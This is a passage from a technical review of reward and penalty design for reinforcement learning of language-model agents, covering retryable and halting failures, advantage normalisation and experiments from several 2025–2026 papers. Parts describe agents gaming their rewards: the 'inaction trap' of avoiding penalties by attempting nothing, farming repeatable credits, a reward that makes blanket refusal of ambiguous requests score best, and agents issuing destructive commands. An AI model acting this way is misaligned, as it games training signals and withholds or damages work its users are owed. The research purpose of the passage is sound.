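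On the other hand, the advantage of the success falls from 2.65 to 2.09. The three retryable failures have a combined advantage of 1.38, so 40 per cent of the total positive advantage goes to failures. A larger H makes this worse. At H = 10, the success has an advantage of 1.16 and each retryable failure has 0.94, so training hardly distinguishes between them.

The effect fades as the agent stops halting. In a group with s successes and h halting failures, a retryable failure is above the mean when

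h(H − c) > s(1 + c).

With a retryable penalty of c = 0.1 and a halting penalty of H = 1, retryable failures have a positive advantage only when there are more than 1.2 halting failures per success. If one of the eight attempts halts, one succeeds and six fail retryably, training makes the retryable failures less likely. At H = 10, one halting failure is enough to keep their advantage positive, even if six of the other attempts succeed. Raising H therefore prolongs the period in which training reinforces retryable failures.

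Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, regard any reinforcement of failed attempts as a flaw. They trained a language model to judge which of two answers was correct, with a reward of −1 for a moderately wrong judgement and −2 for a badly wrong one. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a moderately wrong judgement had an advantage of +0.125. In a representative early training batch, 18 per cent of attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

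Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness, which they set at 0. In the group of eight, the advantages before division by the standard deviation would then be 1, −0.1 and −1. Training would make both kinds of failure less likely, pushing ten times as hard against the halting ones. The remedy modestly improved scores outside the training subject but lowered them within it. Models trained on coding problems with this baseline scored 61.7 per cent on maths and 65.5 per cent on coding, compared with 60.2 and 67.1 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Models trained on maths gained only 0.2 points on coding and lost 1.5 on maths.

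Garg and colleagues' objection is strongest when partial credit is a poor measure of progress. In the running example, a retryable failure has value because the agent can still succeed. If the agent continues with the careful action, which is worth 0.60, the failure and what follows are worth 0.50 on average. When the time limit ends an attempt after such a failure, the return leaves out the value of what would have followed, and group-relative training has no value estimate to add at the cut-off. Letting attempts run until they succeed or halt solves the problem but makes episodes longer.

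### When the size of a penalty stops mattering

Suppose a group contains only two different returns, and k of its n attempts have the higher one. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

√((n − k)/k) for the higher return and −√(k/(n − k)) for the lower.

When a group contains only two different returns, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. In a group of four retryable and four halting failures, the advantages are +1 for the retryable failures and −1 for the halting ones, whether the penalties are 0.1 and 0.2 or 0.1 and 1. Without the division, they are ±0.05 in the first case and ±0.45 in the second.

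A very small retry penalty c can still discourage retrying strongly. If all eight attempts succeed, four of them at once and four after one retry, the returns are 1 and 1 − c. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any c above zero, so c = 0.001 discourages retrying as strongly as c = 0.5. Some implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect only when c is not much larger than that constant.

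When a group contains three different returns, they affect the advantages only through the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the group of eight, the gap between success and retryable failure is 1 + c, and the gap between retryable and halting failure is H − c. Doubling both gaps leaves the advantages unchanged. Raising H alone changes the advantages, but towards a limit, because no attempt in a group of n can have an advantage below −√(n − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight.

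This limit can reverse the choice between careful and risky. With one-turn attempts and c = 0.1, the careful action is better when H is above 3.4, as on the last attempt before a timeout without a penalty. Without division, the average update favours the better action. With division, the average update favours the risky action however large H is, given groups of eight attempts from an agent that chooses both actions equally often. About a third of these groups contain a crash, and their updates favour the careful action. The rest contain no crash, and their updates favour the risky action because it succeeds more often. Even when H is very large, the combined effect of the groups without a crash is about 1.8 times as strong as that of the groups with one.

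A designer should therefore check how the training code scales advantages before relying on a calculated value of H. If the code doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, penalty sizes keep their effect, but groups with a large penalty produce much larger updates than others. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch is a compromise that keeps penalty sizes comparable between groups. If the code divides group by group, changing the order of the outcomes, or how often each occurs, has more effect than fine adjustments to c and H.

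### What makes an extra signal useful

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain the benefit of extra penalties in terms of the variance of returns within a group. They write the return of an attempt as R = O + βΦ, where O is the reward for the outcome, Φ is an additional signal about how the agent got there, and β is its weight. The variance of the return in a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

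The last term is positive if attempts with a better outcome also tend to have a better signal. In the group of eight, O is 1 for the success and 0 otherwise, Φ is the penalty, and β is set to 1. The three terms are then 0.109, 0.215 and 0.134, for a total of 0.459. Nearly half of the variance comes from differences between the penalties.

If every attempt in the group fails, O is constant, so Var(O) and Cov(O, Φ) are zero and only β²Var(Φ) remains. Li and Shi conclude that an additional signal can help only if it varies within the group, which requires the agent to reach states with different values of the signal. A flat failure penalty never varies in an all-failed group, but graded penalties do if the agent halts in some attempts and not in others. A reward for partial progress doesn't vary when no attempt makes any progress.

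Their own penalties are for breaking rules, such as deleting files or calling someone outside business hours, which need not affect whether the task succeeds. The same algebra applies to c and H. But the condition is a minimum requirement, because random penalties would also vary within a group. Once the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group with any variance. Extra variance then changes which differences between attempts the update reflects, without making the update larger.

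Li and Shi normalise outcomes and penalties separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward does not swamp the rarer penalties. They apply each penalty to the tokens of the offending action instead of the whole attempt. In one of their tasks, merging these signals into a single return doubled the number of episodes needed, though this comparison does not separate the effects of the two techniques.

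The opposite risk is that the penalties outweigh the outcome. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that when a designer adds other rewards to the reward for correctness and normalises the sum, a correct attempt can have a negative advantage. For example, if seven attempts succeed without retries and an eighth succeeds after three, the first seven each have a return of 1 and the eighth has a return of 0.7. The eighth attempt then has an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight.

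Under separate normalisation, the outcomes in this group contribute nothing, because all eight are successes, and the penalties contribute −2.65 times whatever weight w the designer has given them. In the earlier group with one success, the combined advantages, applied to whole attempts, would be

success: 2.65 + 1.16w

retryable failure: −0.38 + 0.94w

halting failure: −0.38 − 1.00w

A weight below 0.40 keeps the retryable failures negative while still discouraging halting more strongly. Multiplying c and H by the same number changes nothing here, so w sets the overall strength of the penalties instead.

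### Other ways to treat all-failed groups

Most methods for handling all-failed groups assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and one fixed reward for a wrong one. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that ordinary GRPO then gives every failure in a group the same advantage, whatever the type of error. The table shows how several of these methods would treat graded returns, with c = 0.1 and H = 1.

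| Method | Eight halting failures | Three retryable and five halting failures |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with graded penalties | No update | +1.29 and −0.77 |
| Discarding groups without a success | No update | No update |
| Entropy-based advantages | Negative, varying by token | +1.29 and −0.77 |
| Imaginary success added to the group | −0.35 each | +0.57 and −0.79 |
| Baseline of at least 0, undivided | −1 each | −0.1 and −1 |

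*DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which all attempts are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Its filter depends only on correctness, so it discards a group of failed attempts even when they include two kinds of failure with different penalties that training could use. A filter on the variance of the returns would keep that group.

Discarding groups wastes many attempts when success is rare. If attempts succeed with probability p, getting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). This is about 5 attempts at p = 0.2 and 100 at p = 0.01. DAPO reached the same performance in fewer training steps with the filter than without it, but each step may require many more attempts. When Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model using the same number of attempts for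 each method, it scored 68.2 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark with the filter and 83.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO.

The filter also changes the balance between learning from successes and learning from failures. On a hard task, it rarely removes a success, because a success nearly always has failures in the same group. Most failures are in all-failed groups, where their advantage would have been zero, and the filter keeps only the failures in mixed groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that below a success rate of one half, the filter therefore amplifies the average push away from wrong answers more than the average pull towards right ones.

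Le and colleagues keep the groups with equal rewards and set each token's advantage using its *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model was about that token. In an all-failed group, the token at position t has the advantage −w(E_max − E_t), where E_t is its entropy, E_max is the highest entropy in the response and w is a weight. The penalty is largest for the tokens the model was most sure of, and small or zero where it was choosing between different lines of reasoning. On six maths benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.84 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.15 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter one.

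The rule treats eight crashes the same as eight retryable failures. A group containing both has unequal returns, so the method falls back on ordinary GRPO. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) objects that entropy cannot separate valuable exploration from harmful errors. An uncertain choice that led to a crash is treated as leniently as one that led to a harmless error message.

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary attempt with the maximum reward to every group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Eight equal failures are then below the mean, and each has an advantage of −0.35 whatever the penalty, because the augmented group has only two reward levels. If the group contains both kinds of failure, the penalties still affect the advantages, but the imaginary success raises the mean and reduces the advantage of a retryable failure from 1.29 to 0.57.

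In a group with an imaginary success, the advantages of the real attempts add up to less than zero, so training lowers the probabilities of responses more than it raises them. Training can then become unstable, because a negative advantage makes one response less likely without indicating a better one. Nan and colleagues show a training run that collapsed under a simpler scheme, which gave every wrong answer a fixed advantage of −1 and every right answer 0.1. The number of fully solved questions dropped sharply. Their own method limits how far a single update can change the probabilities, with a tighter limit for negative advantages than for positive ones. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, the first answer from the model trained with this method was correct 10.9 per cent of the time, against 10.0 per cent for GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 60 per cent of the problems, against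 53 per cent for the GRPO model.

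## What happened in training runs with language-model agents

Several groups have trained language-model agents with penalties that depend on the kind of failure. They usually did not run a comparison in which every failure carried the same penalty, so their results are better evidence about whole training recipes than about the grading alone. In one case, training became stable only after the researchers turned a retryable failure into a halting one.

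### Reward levels for generated code

Failures of generated programs have a natural order. A program may fail to compile, compile but crash, or run but give wrong answers. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training language models to write code, based its rewards on this order. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) used a scale with more levels to train the language model GLM-4.7-Flash on C++ exercises in which it returns the complete contents of every file it changes.

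| Outcome | CodeRL | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited edit or runtime violation | No separate level | −1 |
| Response the parser cannot read | No separate level | −0.8 |
| Program does not compile | −1 | −0.5 |
| Program crashes | −0.6 | No separate level |
| Program runs out of time | No separate level | −0.5 |
| Program runs but fails tests | −0.3 | 0.6 × share of tests passed |
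| Program passes all tests | +1 | +1 |

Mishra and colleagues also subtract 0.1 for a formatting error that the parser can recover from, such as a file label in the wrong style.

Neither scale separates retryable from halting failures. Each response is a whole training episode, so every failure is halting, and the size of the penalty depends on how far the program got. CodeRL gives compile errors the largest penalty, although in practice a coding agent can often fix them easily because the compiler reports where the problem is.

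Unlike a flat penalty, the levels still provide a signal when every attempt fails. Suppose eight attempts are scored on the second scale: four do not compile, one compiles but passes no tests, and three pass half the tests. Their rewards are −0.5, 0 and 0.3 respectively, and the mean over all eight attempts is −0.1375. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.36, +0.14 and +0.44. Training reinforces even the program that passes no tests, because it scores higher than the four that do not compile.

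The scale also keeps partial success well below full success. With ten tests, each of the first nine passed adds 0.06 to the reward, and the tenth adds 0.46.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of these levels, because no run used the same exercises with a flat penalty. In the run on a phone-number exercise, Mishra and colleagues replaced the scale with the average of twelve yes-or-no checks, each worth +1 or −1, so a program that passed ten of the twelve scored 2/3. The resulting model solved an average of 11.25 out of 26 test exercises on the first try, compared with 9.5 for an earlier version trained only on example solutions and repairs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 7.5 to 15 and 5.75 to 13.5, overlap for most of their length, and other reinforcement-learning runs took place between the two versions. Success on the phone-number exercise rose from one trial in four to all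 four, but on another exercise it fell from three in four to none.

### Graded penalties without changing the model

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies graded penalties to a system that leaves the language model itself unchanged. Solvita solves programming-contest problems with four cooperating agents: one plans, one writes the program, the Oracle builds tests, and the Hacker looks for inputs that break the program. The system learns which stored strategy to use for which kind of problem. Most of the agents do this with a *contextual bandit*, a learner that makes one choice at a time and receives a reward for each.

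When the Oracle fails to produce usable tests, the strategy it chose gets one of three penalties: 1.0 for a crash, 0.7 for failing its own checks, and 0.6 if it has no valid tests or is not ready. The Hacker gets a penalty of 0.6 when none of its attack inputs is valid, plus 0.1 for each compilation failure, with these additions capped at 0.3. Li and colleagues added the Hacker's penalty because repeated failures would otherwise give no signal, and the system would keep using the same attack method.

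The penalty levels affect how soon the system drops a strategy. It retires any entry whose average reward is below −0.3 after at least 20 uses. Suppose an Oracle strategy either succeeds fully, for a reward of 1, or fails in the same way every time with penalty f. Its average reward falls below −0.3 when its success rate is below

(f − 0.3)/(1 + f).

This is 35 per cent for a strategy that crashes and about 19 per cent for one that produces no valid tests. The grading therefore allows strategies with milder failures to continue for longer. It also creates a hot stove effect, because a low average cannot be corrected once the strategy is retired.

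On the CodeContests benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the language model, the four agents solved 67.7 per cent of problems before any of this learning. Adding only the Oracle's learned strategies raised this to 74.1 per cent after 4,500 training problems, and adding only the Hacker's raised it to 72.0 per cent. The complete trained system reached 82.4 per cent. These comparisons add or remove whole components, so they don't isolate the effect of grading the penalties. A flat penalty for every failed strategy might have worked just as well, but Li and colleagues don't report testing one.

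### Penalties on harmful actions

The RLVP experiments come closer to testing a penalty by itself, because they compare it with training on the outcome alone. Li and Shi penalise actions that break a rule but let the episode continue, so a violation is a retryable failure with its own penalty, λ. They also give a small credit for following the rule.

The researchers' most realistic test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing shell commands. The rules forbade destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each method.

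| Average over five seeds | With penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

With the penalty, violations fell by a factor of 5.6. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05, so the agent did not reduce violations simply by doing less. Results varied a good deal between seeds, but the worst seed with the penalty still had fewer violations than the best seed without it.

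The result is little evidence of how much task success an agent loses by being safer, because both agents failed about nine tasks in ten and the penalty had hardly any success to reduce. A more capable agent may use risky commands because they help it complete tasks, in which case avoiding them would lower its success rate. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in stronger models but have not tested this.

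Agents combined high success with few violations in simpler, custom-built tasks in system administration and customer service. The rules included checking a precondition before acting, reading a file before changing it, and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the penalty and its companion credit broke no rules in nearly all episodes, and still took about as many actions. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

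The rule against repeating a refused request suggests making the retry penalty c larger for an exact repeat than for a changed attempt, since the exact repeat is less likely to succeed.

### Better behaviour without success

A penalty can change an agent's behaviour long before the agent can solve its task. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software, but the task was so hard for the model that it fixed essentially none. They rewarded running tests and making edits, and penalised rerunning a failed command or editing without testing.

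With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the penalties and credits, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, and repeated errors and untested edits fell towards zero. Some of the increase in productive actions follows directly from rewarding them, as the researchers acknowledge, but the fall in penalised actions does not. The success rate stayed at zero under both methods.

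This matches the earlier calculation for groups in which every attempt fails. Learning to run tests may help an agent later, but the experiment was too short, or the model too weak, to establish that.

In another of their tasks, a chain of four file operations, 65 per cent of updates were empty when training used the outcome reward alone, because every attempt in the group had failed in the same way. DAPO's repeated sampling lowered this share to 54 per cent but generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. Penalties for breaking rules, combined with credits for verified progress, lowered it to 8 per cent without additional sampling. The experiment did not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the credits.

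### The inaction trap

The same signal can teach an agent to stop trying. Li and Shi demonstrated this in automated theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks each step of a proof. An invalid step produces an error, after which the agent can try another, so it is a retryable failure. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, with five different signals and three seeds for each:

| Signal | Result |
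|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Continued to solve problems on every seed |
| Credit for progress towards the goal | Continued to solve problems on every seed |
| Credit for progress, paid only if the proof succeeds | Continued to solve problems, with the most consistent results |
| Penalty for invalid steps, with no credit or outcome reward | Fell to essentially zero success on every seed |
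| The same penalty with credit for progress | Fell to zero on two seeds, reached full success on one |

The fourth row shows the *inaction trap*. The penalty only discourages invalid steps, so an agent can avoid it by attempting nothing.

The running example leads to the same outcome if success brings no reward and quitting has no penalty. With c = 0.1 and H = 0, the careful action has a value of −0.4, the risky one −0.07, and quitting 0. Quitting remains best however small c is. With the usual reward of 1 for success, the careful action has a value of 0.6, the risky one 0.77, and quitting still 0.

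A penalty for quitting would also keep the agent working, even if success earned nothing. With H = 1, quitting is worth −1 and the careful action −0.4. But the agent would then work only to avoid penalties. A crash would no longer forfeit a reward, and the risky action, worth −0.23, would be better than the careful one. The theorem-proving experiment had no penalty for giving up, so it shows that penalising errors alone leads to inaction, but not that every system of pure penalties does.

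The experiment also doesn't fully identify the cause, because the failing signal in the fourth row lacked both an outcome reward and a credit, and no run added only the outcome reward. Li and Shi report which signals survived but put little weight on the exact success rates, because results at this scale varied widely between seeds.

Their experiment with a simulated airline's customer service produced a similar collapse. General rules, such as asking for confirmation before calling the booking system, led the agent to stop making the risky calls within a few rounds of training, though many customers' requests need them. The researchers then wrote rules based on the airline's own policies, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, and phased them out early in training. These rules avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. In one comparison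 over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy-based rules.

### Four rules for designing penalties

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that software can check. Do not penalise a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
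3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that follows the rule.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the desired action early in training, and define it so that the agent cannot easily satisfy the check without doing what the designer wants.

A retry penalty for a malformed tool call satisfies the first rule. A penalty for every step does not, and it slowed learning in the chained file tasks. A halting penalty for giving up can also satisfy the rule, even though giving up may seem like a failure to act. An agent that ends its run by submitting or declaring the work finished takes an identifiable action, which the software can penalise if the task is undone.

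The third rule changes the incentives more than the others do. A penalty of 0.1 for a malformed call and a credit of 0.1 for a well-formed one both favour well-formed calls, but the credit also rewards the agent for making more calls. If the agent can collect the credit repeatedly without finishing, the credit works like the positive step reward that made slow policies best in the running example. Li and Shi reduce this risk by giving the credit only when the agent meets an obligation that is still open, and by phasing it out once the agent follows the rules reliably. In the chained file tasks, agents that kept receiving the credit drifted towards longer episodes full of unnecessary rule-following.

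One task demonstrates the first part of the fourth rule. A protected file looks writable but silently ignores changes until the agent requests access. The untrained model never read the file that contained this requirement, even when the instructions mentioned it. Rewards and penalties could not reinforce an action that never occurred, so every method based on rewards alone stayed at zero. After one scripted demonstration, the agent learned to solve the task every time. Penalties can discourage the wrong action in such a task, but they do not help an agent find the right action if it never tries it.

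For the second part, the researchers compared a fixed rule with a model that judged its own violations. The model detected every violation, and about 6 per cent of its reports were false alarms, but training on its judgements left success at zero. Training with the fixed rule gave an average success of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three seeds. One fully successful seed and two complete failures would give those figures, so even the fixed rule seems to have been unreliable in this task.

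The evidence for the complete recipe is stronger than for any single rule. In an ablation on unfamiliar tasks, only the complete recipe achieved both high success and few violations across the seeds. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. People had to write the rules by hand, and the tests used simulated tasks rather than the live telephone calls that motivated the work.

### When a small retry penalty was not enough

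In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the opposite experience with malformed tool calls. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on a mix of software repairs, terminal tasks and office work. In the office tasks, called Claw-Anything, the agent handles email, calendars and documents through software tools. A second language model helps score the result between 0 and 1, and scores of 0.7 or higher receive the full reward of 1.

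The scoring was too lenient towards invalid calls. At step 93 of training, one attempt received the full reward although the software had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, rejected calls appeared in every office attempt in the training batch and affected 94.3 per cent of turns, after which the reward collapsed.

In one attempt, the agent shortened a required label. The error message gave the correct form, but the agent kept making invalid calls and was rejected 65 times in 130 turns. The environment let it retry each time, but by then it had little chance of succeeding.

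The researchers went back to earlier saved versions of the model and changed the set-up three times:

| Restarted from | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each format error, with a minimum reward of 0 | Performance degraded again at step 146 |
| Step 130 | Halve the limit on response length and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 | Collapse at step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the episode with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call | Stable until step 270 |

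The last change turned a retryable failure into a halting one. The halting penalty H was zero, but the agent lost all the reward it could have earned in the episode, including credit for work it had already done.

Ending the episode at the first malformed call may have helped partly because group-relative training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues used a variant that compares each of eight attempts with the average of the other seven and does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose an attempt completes its task after three malformed calls, and the other seven average 0.3. With a deduction of 0.1 per error, the attempt receives 0.7 and has an advantage of +0.4, so training reinforces the malformed calls along with the rest of the attempt. If the first malformed call ends the episode, the attempt receives 0 and has an advantage of −0.3. Because no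 reward is below zero, an attempt that ends this way can never have a positive advantage.

### What the minimum reward does

The deduction was also weaker than it looked, because the reward could not fall below zero:

| Score before deductions | Malformed calls | Reward after deductions | Reward if the first malformed call ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
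| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Errors after the tenth carry no penalty, even if the agent completes the task. No error carries a penalty in an attempt with a score of zero. The retry penalty c is therefore 0.1 for successful attempts with few errors and zero for the worst attempts.

The minimum reward of zero also removes differences between failures. If eight attempts fail with 5, 10, 20 or more malformed calls each, all receive zero, and training cannot favour the attempts with fewer errors. Without the minimum, they would receive −0.5, −1, −2 and so on, but an attempt with 90 errors would receive −9 and dominate its group. A designer could instead cap the total deduction at a larger number, or deduct 0.1 times the share of calls that were malformed.

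Ending the episode at the first error does not restore those differences, because it also gives zero reward to every attempt with a malformed call. Attempts with ten or more errors, including the one with 90 rejected calls, would receive zero under either the deduction or termination. Otherwise successful attempts with one to nine errors kept some reward under the deduction but received none under termination.

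### Why the comparison is not controlled

The last restart, from step 170, does not establish that the new rule kept training stable. The previous run had passed the same step without the rule and collapsed at step 187, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the restart without the rule, and such a run might also have stayed stable by chance. They made each change only once, in a single run, in response to a failure. They also redistributed computing capacity among the tasks after synchronisation cycle 170, which may be the same point in training, so the rule may not have been the only change.

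The final run also kept the shorter limits, the deduction and the stricter checks that an action had taken effect, so its success may depend on the combination. It covers 100 steps, only moderately more than the 76 before the first repaired run degraded and the 57 before the second collapsed.

Another experiment from the same project suggests that ending the interaction after a failure does not guarantee stable training. In the second stage of training, a malformed call in an office task carried a deduction of 0.1 and ended the interaction. Zhang and colleagues compared updates that mixed all tasks with updates that used one task at a time. With single-task updates, the office reward fell to zero at step 25 and tool use broke down. Training remained stable with mixed updates, so the way the training code combined tasks was enough on its own to cause the collapse.

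Ending the episode at the first error also suits only an agent that already formats most calls correctly. A later model in the same project took about eight turns per office task. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a malformed call, 92 per cent of eight-turn episodes contain none, but at 10 per cent only 43 per cent do. At the error rate of step 95, nearly every episode would have ended on the first turn with the same reward of zero, leaving the agent almost nothing to learn from. Going back to a version of the model that made fewer formatting errors was therefore probably necessary for the rule to work.

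The penalty for running out of time or turns also depended on the task. An office attempt that exceeded its limit received zero reward, because the researchers thought long office runs probably meant repeated or invalid calls. In the coding and terminal tasks, the software checked whatever work the agent had finished and multiplied the reward by 0.8. The timeout penalty in those tasks therefore ranged from zero for an attempt that had earned nothing to 0.2 for one that had completed the task.

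### Learning to recover

A retryable failure is useful only if the agent tries again and improves its attempt. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made tools fail to test whether agents try again. In one part of their benchmark, the agent's first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, a rate-limit error or a garbled reply. The agent received full credit if it then called the correct tool again, and none if it gave up or repeated a wrong call.

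The benchmark starts from 199 tasks and has 22 kinds of disturbance. Across 21 models, runtime errors of this kind lowered accuracy by roughly 30 per cent, while typing mistakes and rephrased instructions lowered it by less than 5 per cent. Larger models did not reliably close the gap. A single error on the first call was enough to cause the loss, so many agents evidently fail to retry when the environment allows it.

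Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tasks with misspelt requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no runtime errors. Compared with a model trained on clean versions of the tasks, it closed about 27 per cent of the gap for runtime errors. Its accuracy on undisturbed tasks was almost the same, at 0.643 against 0.638. The researchers suggest that training on difficult inputs made the agent more persistent, even though the training did not reward retries or penalise giving up.

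Retrying always helps in this benchmark because the error is always temporary. Even an "access denied" error disappears on the next call, although outside the benchmark it often means that retrying is futile. An agent with a very low retry penalty c and a high penalty for giving up would probably do well here, even if it could not recognise a hopeless task.

*Fission-GRPO* (2026) directly trains agents to recover from tool errors. When an error makes an attempt fail, the method adds feedback about the error to the conversation and samples several continuations from that point. Training then compares these continuations with each other instead of comparing whole attempts.

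An agent's success can depend on how it retries, as well as on whether it does. In Solvita, the program-writing agent repairs a faulty program by editing only the part it has diagnosed, and accepts an edit only if every test that passed before still passes. Li and colleagues compared this with rewriting the whole program on each retry, with at most eight attempts either way. With GPT-5.4, editing solved 82.4 per cent of CodeContests problems and rewriting solved 75.8 per cent. On the harder AetherCode benchmark, the figures were 49.3 and 41.3 per cent. Rewriting often broke something that had already worked. In the running example, a retry leaves the odds of success unchanged, but in general a retry can improve them by preserving progress or worsen them by discarding it.

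Success after a failure can also rise for two different reasons, because an agent may make fewer initial errors or correct more of them. Mishra and colleagues measured both by giving their models a second round after showing them the failed tests:

| Model | Solved in round one, of 26 | Solved by round two | Share of first-round failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 4.50 | 15.7% |
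| Trained on 1,117 examples | 6.00 | 10.25 | 21.2% |
| Trained on 260 examples | 9.50 | 12.00 | 15.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on the phone-number exercise | 11.25 | 15.25 | 27.1% |

The model trained on 260 examples solved far more exercises at the first attempt than the untrained one, but it was no better at repairing its failures. Reinforcement learning then added 3.25 solved exercises, 1.75 from better first attempts and 1.5 from additional repairs. The repair rates are based on only 66 failures before reinforcement learning and 59 after it, and their confidence intervals overlap. The training exercises also contained prepared faults with a diagnosis attached, which are easier to repair than the model's own mistakes, where it has to interpret a test report.

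*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and can use a tool to crop and enlarge part of a picture. Training mostly reduced the errors that using the tool had caused. It did much less to help the models use the tool to correct answers they would otherwise have got wrong. A drop in failures during training is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to recover from them.

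## Checking a set of penalties for unwanted responses

Some of these failures, such as the inaction trap in the theorem-proving runs, were predictable from simple arithmetic. Before training, a designer can compute the return for every way an episode can end or stall, compare pairs of episodes that people would rank with confidence, and work out the failure rate at which acting is no better than not acting.

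### Every way an episode can end

Suppose the running example has a limit of five turns, with c = 0.1, H = 2 and no penalty for running out of time. A real coding agent can usually also run harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, so the list of unwanted responses has to include stalling.

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 1 |
| Four retryable failures, then success | 0.6 |
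| Harmless commands until time runs out | 0 |
| Five retryable failures, then out of time | −0.5 |
| Quitting on the first turn | −2 |
| Crash on the first attempt | −2 |

Listing files until time runs out has a return of 0, the highest of any episode that achieves nothing. The agent now compares trying with this return instead of the −H from quitting, so H has no effect on whether it tries. For an action that never crashes, trying is worthwhile only if each attempt succeeds with probability above c/(c + 1), or about 0.09. When quitting was the only alternative, the threshold was c/(c + 1 + H), or about 0.03.

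Deducting 0.1 for each harmless command would lower the return from stalling to −0.5, the same as for five failed attempts. Trying would then be better than stalling if it had any chance of success. But the deduction would also discourage the agent from reading a file before changing it.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a reward with this kind of flaw, included on purpose. It scores a model that answers questions about images and can refuse to answer:

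| Request | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

On ambiguous requests, refusing scores 1.5 more than answering, whatever the image contains. A model that cannot tell whether a request is risky or benign should refuse once the probability of risk exceeds one third. A second version of the reward gives ambiguous requests −0.2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering, which removes the advantage of refusing them all.

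### Pairs of episodes

People often find it hard to score an episode but easy to say which of two is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses such comparisons to check published reward functions. The team reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully specified its task, so they did this mostly by writing to the researchers.

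They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Both undiscounted returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The usual cause is a reward for progress. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives the example of a car that earns 1 for each of four steps and loses 1 when it crashes. Its return is 3, whereas the return for staying parked is 0.

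One of the seven functions has graded penalties, deducting 50 for a collision, 10 for running a red light and 1 for ending in the wrong lane. But it also deducts 50 for running out of time, so a car that never moves loses as much at the end as a car that crashes. The car that crashes scores better on the terms for speed and distance.

The same check reveals a fault in the running example. With c = 0.1 and H = 2, an agent that quits after five harmless failures gets a return of −2.5, while one that crashes immediately gets −2. Most designers would prefer the first episode. They could rank it higher by giving quitting its own penalty K, with K + 5c < H, which here means K < 1.5.

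Each comparison of this kind limits which penalties are acceptable. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) turns this into a general method for rewards that are weighted sums. People's preferences between outcomes define a region of acceptable weights, and asking more questions narrows it.

A list of comparisons can also produce a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's ranking. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree and there are no ties, the coefficient is

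(P − Q)/(P + Q).

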